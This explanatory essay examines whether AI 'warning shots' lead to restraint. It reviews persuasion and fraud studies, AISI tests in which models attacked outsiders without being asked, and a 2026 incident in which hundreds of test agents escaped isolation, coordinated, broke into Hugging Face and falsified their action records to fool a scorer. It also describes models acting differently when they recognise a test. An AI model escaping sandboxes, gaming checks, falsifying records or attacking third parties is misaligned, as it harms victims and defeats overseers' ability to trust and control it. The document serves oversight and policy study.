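After 43 of the debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it replied within a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It could therefore make many more factual claims, and conversations with more claims changed more minds whether or not the claims were true. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

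The fourth experiment measured real donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. However, the sums were small, and the participants were paid and had agreed to talk. The typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a campaign would find it much harder to get that much of a stranger's attention.

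Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An AI system would therefore probably have to keep talking to people to have lasting political influence.

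*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied scams in which criminals spend weeks building a romantic relationship before asking for an investment. In a week-long blinded experiment, participants trusted an AI agent more than human operators and were more likely to do what it asked, with a compliance rate of 46%. The researchers also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam organizations and concluded that 87% of the work consists of routine conversation that AI could take over.

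For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails (fraudulent messages that pose as genuine ones) to 108 older volunteers. The emails succeeded with 11% of them. A criminal who can send thousands of messages cheaply doesn't need a high success rate, though this rate alone doesn't show that AI writes better phishing emails than criminals do.

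In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), AI models posed as sellers in an online marketplace and tried to get buyers to pay for delivery of goods that would never arrive. The buyers paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%, and each payment cost only about 2.5 cents to obtain. Because the buyers were also AI models, the 61% is weak evidence of how often people would pay. The experiment is better evidence of the sellers' willingness to commit fraud. In 472 conversations, the selling model recognized that it was taking part in a scam, which usually, but not always, made it stop.

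All three fraud studies are about misuse, because the researchers told the models to deceive people. They support step 1 but provide almost no evidence about step 2.

### Robots and laboratories

Robots do much worse, especially in unfamiliar conditions. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general-purpose robot control programs on simulated tabletop tasks. All four did worse when conditions differed from those in training, and one fell from a 53.9% success rate to 34.3%. The team behind the benchmark also built that program, so the results aren't independent, and a simulator can't fully reproduce friction or poor lighting. But *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which tested physical robots, also concludes that such programs still struggle in ordinary surroundings, where the camera angle, the wording of an instruction or the height of a table may change.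 It reports more than 700 physical trials on each of three tasks and stresses how slow such testing is, which helps explain why there is less evidence about robots than about hacking.

Low success rates can hide a lot of progress. One program in the *X2Real* tests completed only 4.85% of tasks even in familiar conditions, but scored 34.2 for partial progress. If a robot gets each stage of a ten-stage task right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 35% of the time. At 97% per stage, that rises to about 74%. In hacking, the best model similarly went from completing half the steps of The Last Ones to finishing it regularly within a few months. Robots may improve more slowly because physical practice takes time and breaks things, but a low score today is weak evidence that capable robots are far off.

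An AI system could also cause physical harm through people who do laboratory work for it. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those who had help from AI models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those who had only the internet. These successes are too few to rule out that AI help doubles a novice's chances. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

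AISI's own research is more worrying. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed. The results may differ partly because writing a good plan is easier than carrying out every step of one. Neither set of results shows what a misaligned system could do by hiring trained technicians, who wouldn't have a novice's difficulties.

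### What the tests imply about the interval

The evidence supports step 1 as a description of 2026. AI models could take over simulated company networks and persuade people better than experts could, while general-purpose robots still failed at many tabletop tasks. Estimating a number of years from this evidence is much harder.

If the interval began in April 2026, when a model first finished The Last Ones, it is at least five months long, because robots were still unreliable in tests published that September. The tests don't set an upper limit. A law needed two years in the earlier illustration, so the evidence so far doesn't show that governments will have enough time.

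No single test could show when the interval before physical danger will end, because each measures one skill under its own conditions. Steps in a simulated attack, shifts in opinion and completed robot tasks have no common scale, and none of the tests has a score at which harm becomes serious. A system could also get physical power without good robots, by taking over industrial equipment or paying people to work for it, and a robot benchmark would miss both routes. Tests of agents that earn or steal money are more relevant to paying people, but they don't measure what the money could buy.

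### Unrequested attacks in simulation

To test step 2, researchers need to see what a model does when nobody has told it to cause harm. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) did this at AISI before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* tested whether the model would attack outsiders by tampering with software that other people rely on. The researchers gave Astra difficult hacking challenges with specified targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to have been left connected by accident. Another AI model simulated everything, including the people Astra contacted.

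GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Longer runs might have produced higher rates, because some ended before the model could make an attempt.

Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke such behaviour and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. In ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as a target was off limits. Much of the problem was therefore that Astra exploited an unclear rule, although that can't explain the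 four remaining cases.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs and always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated the reply as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A human supervisor who answered Astra's questions might have prevented many of the attacks, but companies use agents largely so that no one has to be available to answer.

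A later AISI investigation suggests that ignorance of the harm doesn't fully explain such behaviour. It followed an incident in July 2026 in which, AISI reported, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the most serious run in simulation, adding to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would cause harm.

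This is good evidence for the first half of step 2. Current models sometimes use means that nobody intended, and researchers can catch them doing it. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But in the attack tests, the models broke the rules to finish a task that testers had set. They resembled the impatient systems described earlier, and a patient system might have behaved perfectly.

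Although Astra has a higher attack rate, OpenAI reports that it is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards. A model can become harder to misuse while becoming more likely to break rules on its own initiative, and people who judged it only by its refusals would miss the second change.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes all these results harder to interpret. The measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run at OpenAI in 2025. By late 2026, evaluation awareness was common enough to spoil some experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of part of their study because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

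A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also distort results in either direction. A model that thinks the people around it are simulated may attack because it expects no real harm. Souly and colleagues thought this might explain some of Astra's attacks. Mythos 5 often claimed that its target was simulated, but for bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the software's owner was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Because a model might convince itself that real people are part of a test, the researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

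A model may instead behave well because it thinks someone is testing its alignment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 attacked less than the company's earlier models in the same study, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its alignment. The researchers think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. Carlsmith worried that more capable systems would show fewer warning signs without becoming safer. Opus 5.5 may be a partial example, but Astra attacked more often than its predecessors, which is evidence against a simple trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

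### From a test result to public alarm

Even a reliable test of capability can't show that harm will follow. AISI, for example, tests models for self-replication, the ability to copy themselves to other computers. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but AISI judged in late 2025 that models would probably fail in the real world, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computers, as Transformer reported. Similarly, a hacker has to get past people watching the network, and a persuader has to find someone willing to listen. These obstacles could delay the first serious harm until systems are much more capable than the ones tested.

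The test results could themselves serve as warnings, but the early response to the hacking results shows how easily officials can treat such evidence as a problem for computer security departments. After two models solved Zero Energy, the NCSC urged organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, keep tested backups and take old systems offline. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. It would help against both criminals and misaligned agents, but it includes no steps for the companies that build the models.

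## Incident reports from 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators all published accounts of the attack, making it the best-documented case of its kind. It also avoids a possible objection to simulated attacks, that the model would have behaved better with real people involved.

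### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a test that gives each agent a piece of software with one known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

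Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but they got past both restrictions. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a note asking others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

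The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would review the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not running.

One agent directed much of this work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, while others tried to falsify their records or interfere with the scoring. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One reluctant agent gave in after another argued that its test would save hundreds of others.

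The attack grew out of this search. Hugging Face hosts datasets from hacking tests, and the agents were looking for clues in them. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face in a public dataset and shared them with the rest. The next morning it found a way to make the company's servers release private files, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. OpenAI reports that the agents went from their first foothold in one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level control over several groups of its machines in less than 13 hours.

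The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for other internal services. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The damage was small for such a deep break-in. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

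About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI says it never meant to release this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off for the test. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. An ordinary customer's agent was therefore unlikely to do the same thing that month. But developers will keep testing their most capable models without filters, because they need to know what the models can do.

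### What the agents were after

Schneier quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already calculate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

The investigators had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer. They had no time to check the sorting in detail, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and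 hoped to find something useful to the group.

There is firmer evidence that the agents knew they were going beyond their task. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorized only the target server. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The agents obeyed that veto but kept breaking into Hugging Face. Ethical doubts seldom changed what they did. Between three and six agents considered telling a human about the misbehaviour, but none did.

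This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the agents used means that nobody intended. It probably also meets Carlsmith's stricter definition of a warning shot, because the agents understood well what wider access would do for them. But they wanted that access to pass a test within a few days. They resemble Alexander's impatient systems far more than his sleeper agents. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

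The agents' willingness to help each other fits the theory less well. Many spent their last hours on experiments that would benefit agents they did not know, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do. The investigators saw hardly any agents that took help without giving it. A researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the habit may have carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it. This collaboration made the group more dangerous than its members were individually, because agents passed on discoveries before their own runs ended.

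The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, showing one command when they had run another. The investigators found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and almost never discussed hiding anything from people, but people investigating an incident have to rely on the same records. A system could therefore become good at deceiving its overseers without ever intending to.

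### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through monitoring software that uses AI to pick out suspicious activity. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but said it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

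On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity by agents inside the company's systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attackers. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier, and it admits that some of the signs might have led to a faster response. Agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in May, and around May 26 an internal team saw both the messages and agents using the internet when this was forbidden. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed an internal service. OpenAI investigated and found that agents had taken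 control of the service. The company replaced it, fixed the known faults and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

OpenAI says that the managers responsible for security incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that laboratories will heed warnings better than governments. OpenAI had technical staff, its own monitoring and the agents' written reasoning, but it still treated the early incidents mainly as security faults.

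Its repairs also closed the route the agents had used but did not change the agents themselves. According to OpenAI, its researchers had trained the main model while the first message board existed. The model may have learned that looking for other agents was worthwhile. This looks like a simple case of the problem Carlsmith raised, in which a developer corrects a system's behaviour but not its aims.

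Alexander hoped that people could intercept the messages of AIs planning a revolt. The July agents weren't planning a revolt, but they discussed their plans at length, in something close to English, on a service that OpenAI ran. Nobody was reading the messages, so nobody stopped the agents in time.

### Other harm during tests

Other developers had similar incidents. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. The incidents went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. These incidents, too, are easy to blame on the test. The faulty set-up explains how the models could reach real organizations, but it does not by itself explain why they attacked them.

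AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 live-internet runs in its report on the incident that led to its simulations of Mythos 5. The report is one of the few on incidents to give a rate, about 8% of runs. The rate comes from hacking tests, where developers encourage models to look for weaknesses, so it can't be assumed to hold for agents that book flights or write reports. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

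### Harm that people chose

Misuse can look much the same to the victim. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The operators got the model to help by pretending to be a security company running defensive tests.

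The agents in GTG-1002's espionage campaign and the ones that attacked Hugging Face both did most of the technical work themselves. But people chose the campaign's targets, whereas no person chose Hugging Face. The campaign was therefore good evidence for step 1 but almost none for step 2.

A breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 was also misuse. The attackers used AI coding agents to exploit weaknesses in the agencies' systems and took large amounts of private data. They gave themselves away partly by changing code faster than people could have written it.

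Fraud with deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, is even further from misalignment. One of the best-documented cases took place slightly earlier, in early 2024. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, and transferred HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to the criminals. People made every decision to deceive, and the AI system produced the faces and voices as instructed.

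These cases suggest a problem for the optimists. Victims of misuse lost money, secrets and private records. The attack on Hugging Face did much less damage but provided far more evidence about misalignment. If people pay attention in proportion to the damage, they will learn mostly about misuse by criminals and spies rather than about misalignment.

A cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI was involved in an incident. Water is a physical service that everybody uses, so a proven AI attack on it might have made a strong impression. But AI's involvement is unconfirmed, and until somebody establishes it, the attack is not evidence about AI.

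### Incidents that nobody reports

Hugging Face at first treated the attack on its systems as human misuse. Its announcement discussed whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model without any, and both possibilities assume a person behind the attack. The public learned five days later that a misaligned agent was responsible. If OpenAI's staff had not found the stolen credentials, the attack might still be attributed to unknown hackers. Misaligned agents could also have carried out some of the other attacks attributed to unknown hackers, and there is no way to tell how many.

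Hugging Face needed AI-assisted monitoring to detect the intrusion, so a smaller company might not have noticed it. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard about the message boards of May and June. Incidents become public only when somebody detects them, traces them to an AI system, and chooses or is required to disclose them, and nobody knows what share of all incidents that is.

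Most of the misalignment incidents described here happened during tests of hacking ability, often with the safeguards off. This may be because such tests provoke misbehaviour that rarely occurs elsewhere, or because developers keep better records of tests than of ordinary work and so catch more of what happens in them. The case reports fit both explanations.

OpenAI helped set the limits of even the fullest of these reports. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions, chose the dates they would cover and could remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, and they took no payment from it apart from free use of its models. But they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour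 had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigations to answer such questions, The Decoder reports, and admits that a full one could take weeks or months.

The investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to point out that an agent had plainly been deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. If misbehaviour on this scale becomes common, people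 will often have to rely on the kind of system under suspicion to learn about it.

Outsiders can't easily check what a company says about its own models. In July, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as a pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI called the same model a research prototype that it had not intended to release. Both descriptions may have been honest, but they give quite different impressions of how close the model was to release.

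### Eight criteria for an effective warning

A mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong sets out eight criteria for judging whether an incident is likely to lead to an adequate response. It argues that policymakers should not wait for a warning shot, because an effective one may never come. The post applies the criteria to pandemics, several military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. It leaves AI systems that act against their developers' wishes for later work. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious case to try the criteria on. The grades in the last column are a judgement based on the incident reports and do not come from the post.

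| Criterion | What it requires | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now | Pass |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger danger | Pass, provisionally |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Fail |
| Sudden | The harm arrives quickly enough to create a shared moment | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | It surprises its audience enough to change their beliefs | Uncertain |
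| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played an important part | Pass |
| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development, not towards more of it | Uncertain |
| Response available | A suitable policy is ready, with people in a position to argue for it | Uncertain |

According to the post, an infrastructure attack is quite likely to meet the early criteria. Hackers have shut down infrastructure before without AI, and the post describes AI assistance in the next attack as almost certain. Such an attack would easily be visceral if it disrupted daily life. For example, the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, led to panic buying although the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The later criteria are harder to meet. People already expect cyberattacks and may get used to a gradual increase, so the next one may not count as sudden or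 unexpected. Backlash is the least likely criterion to be met, because the natural response to an AI attack is to buy AI defences. If a hostile state were responsible, the public would probably direct its anger at that state.

The attack on Hugging Face passes the first criterion because it happened, and it also seems timely. General-purpose robots were still unreliable two months later, so they were probably not yet physically dangerous. This assessment is provisional because nobody knows how long a law would take or how soon robots will become dangerous. One of the investigators has since warned that future groups of agents may conceal their activity better, so people might not get another warning this clear. If she is right, the time to learn from such incidents could end well before robots pose a physical danger.

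The incident was not visceral. Nobody was hurt, no customer lost service for long enough to make it famous, and the stolen datasets mattered mainly to people who test hacking skills. The most disturbing material is the agents' messages urging each other to accept "permadeath" for the good of the group. These came out in late August in a long technical report. A few readers may find them more frightening than a fuel shortage, but most people will never see them.

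The break-in was sudden, taking only a weekend, but the public learned about it gradually. It was first described as an attack by an unknown AI system, then as OpenAI's accident, and more than a month later as the work of about 700 cooperating agents. By the time the most important facts appeared, the news was old. A single, complete announcement in July would have been more likely to create the shared moment that the criterion requires.

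How surprising the attack was depends on the audience. Hugging Face wrote that it matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", so security specialists could take it as confirmation of what they already believed. But the same investigator admitted that she had expected a few agents acting separately, and had been wrong about the scale, the communication and the motive. Misalignment researchers had more to learn from the details of the attack than security specialists had from the fact that it happened. The general public may not have had firm enough expectations to be surprised.

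The incident meets the attribution criterion most clearly. Hugging Face blamed an AI system before it knew whose system it was, and OpenAI accepted responsibility within days. However, the post's criterion is only that people think AI was involved, while step 3 requires them to see that the system was misaligned. Most early comments didn't address misalignment. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under computer crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. Both were discussing what the company did or meant, rather than why the agents attacked, which is what would make the incident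 a warning about more capable systems.

Backlash is harder to grade, partly because several of the other criteria are supposed to predict it. Politicians and laboratories did react, with hearings and pauses among other things. But Hugging Face, the victim, concluded that companies need AI to defend themselves at the attackers' speed. It also complained that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from a hacker. It had to use a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and it advised others to have such a model ready before they need one. Hugging Face said this was no argument against safeguards. Still, if a company follows the advice, its response to an attack by misaligned agents will be to acquire a capable model that nobody outside the company can monitor.

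Schneier suggests another reason the backlash may have been weaker than the event deserved. He wrote that the agents would have caused an international crisis if they had come from a Chinese company. This is plausible, but the crisis might not have helped. Anger at China could have led to sanctions and a faster race, a risk the LessWrong post describes for attacks on infrastructure, and American developers would have been under even less pressure to slow down.

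The post does not grade incidents on the criterion of an available response, because it depends little on the type of incident. In the Hugging Face case, one modest response was ready. METR had published its proposal for independent investigations on July 28, and OpenAI agreed to one the next day. A company can agree to an investigation that quickly when it can set the terms. A binding limit on what developers may train would need a legislature with a suitable bill already drafted and enough members willing to vote for it.

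## What governments and companies did after the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to a direct test of step 4, in which binding restraint follows once people have seen the danger. OpenAI admitted on July 21, 2026 that its agents were responsible. Over the next four months, companies paused some of their training, six technology companies signed a pledge at the White House, and members of Congress proposed several bills, none of which passed. On December 2, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

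| Date and response | Does it bind? | Does it restrain training or release? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23: AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, if passed | It could shut down a running model after an incident | Not passed; its sponsor plans to push for it in the next Congress |
| July 23: FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan audit bill | Yes, if passed | Yes, but only in an emergency | Not passed; one of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
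| July 27: European Union's "omnibus" law on AI | Yes | It postpones duties for high-risk systems | In force |
| August and September: pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Yes, for as long as the company chooses | OpenAI shelved one model; some training had restarted by August 28 |
| September: Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, if passed | Yes, both | Introduced in both chambers, not passed |
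| September 12: pledges to admit outside evaluators | No | No | Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged |
| September 25: US–China channel for AI incidents | No | No | Announced, with another exchange due by November |
| September 29: White House Accord | No | No | Signed by six companies |
| September 29: lawsuit against OpenAI by LASST, an advocacy group | Yes, if a court grants an injunction | It would limit what agents may access | Filed; OpenAI rejects the claim |
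| September 30: Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | No | No | Closed without agreement |
| September 30: Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation of AI companies | Not by itself | No | Open |
| October 1: AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes, if passed | Indirectly, by making developers liable for hacking | Not passed |
| October 7: CLAIM Act | Yes, if passed | Indirectly, by making lawsuits easier | Not passed |

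### Measures that were already under way

Some of these actions look like responses to the attack but began before anyone outside the two companies knew about it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of their audit bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft already covered incident reporting and independent checks on the most advanced ("frontier") models. The FTC confirmed its investigation to Reuters on September 30, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI's disclosure. The European law took effect six days after that disclosure, too soon to be a response.

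Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) two days after OpenAI's announcement, but its text is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident. That date casts doubt on the suggestion in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill may be a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

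The timing of other measures is even more clearly a coincidence. Illinois enacted its frontier safety law, SB 315, on July 6. Financial Express reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June allowing the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and that Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act the same month. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had also proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Warner made the proposal before OpenAI's disclosure and then cited the incident in support of it.

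So the attack caused less legislative activity than a list of dates suggests. This partly favours the optimists, because a warning is more useful when somebody has already drafted a response, and at least two bills were ready within days. Their sponsors could use the incident to argue for them. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breakout when she co-sponsored the audit bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Since the drafting was already done, the delay in Congress since July has had other causes.

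A month before the attack, on June 12, the Commerce Department had also placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. The department lifted the controls later in June.

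This was a binding restraint on a release, and it came far sooner than the two years assumed in the earlier example of legislative delay. But it lasted less than three weeks, and officials were worried about how hackers might use the models, not about what the models might do on their own. Lieu thinks Congress should act because officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". The episode also shows that an administration opposed to new AI rules will use old ones when it sees a threat to national security.

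### What the bills would restrain

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to cut off users or shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The definition of that scenario is very close to the definition of misalignment used here, so step 3 had succeeded with at least two members of Congress before the attack became public.

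The definitions fit the July attack badly, though. They exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the exemption ended when they reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exemption still applied. Most of the known misalignment incidents of 2026 happened during tests, so the same dispute could arise over each of those. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless says that the bill addresses the problems behind the OpenAI attack.

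Under the bill, a company that disobeyed a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. The maximum daily fine would equal about two weeks' revenue for the smallest of them, but less than five hours' revenue for a company that earned $40 billion a year. The bill gives the department no power over training, and a shutdown order could not shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

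Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that companies might treat the government's requirements as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed them. That is a reasonable concern about any minimum standard, although it applies only if companies would otherwise compete on safety. His description of the attack as a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it" is less convincing, because nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

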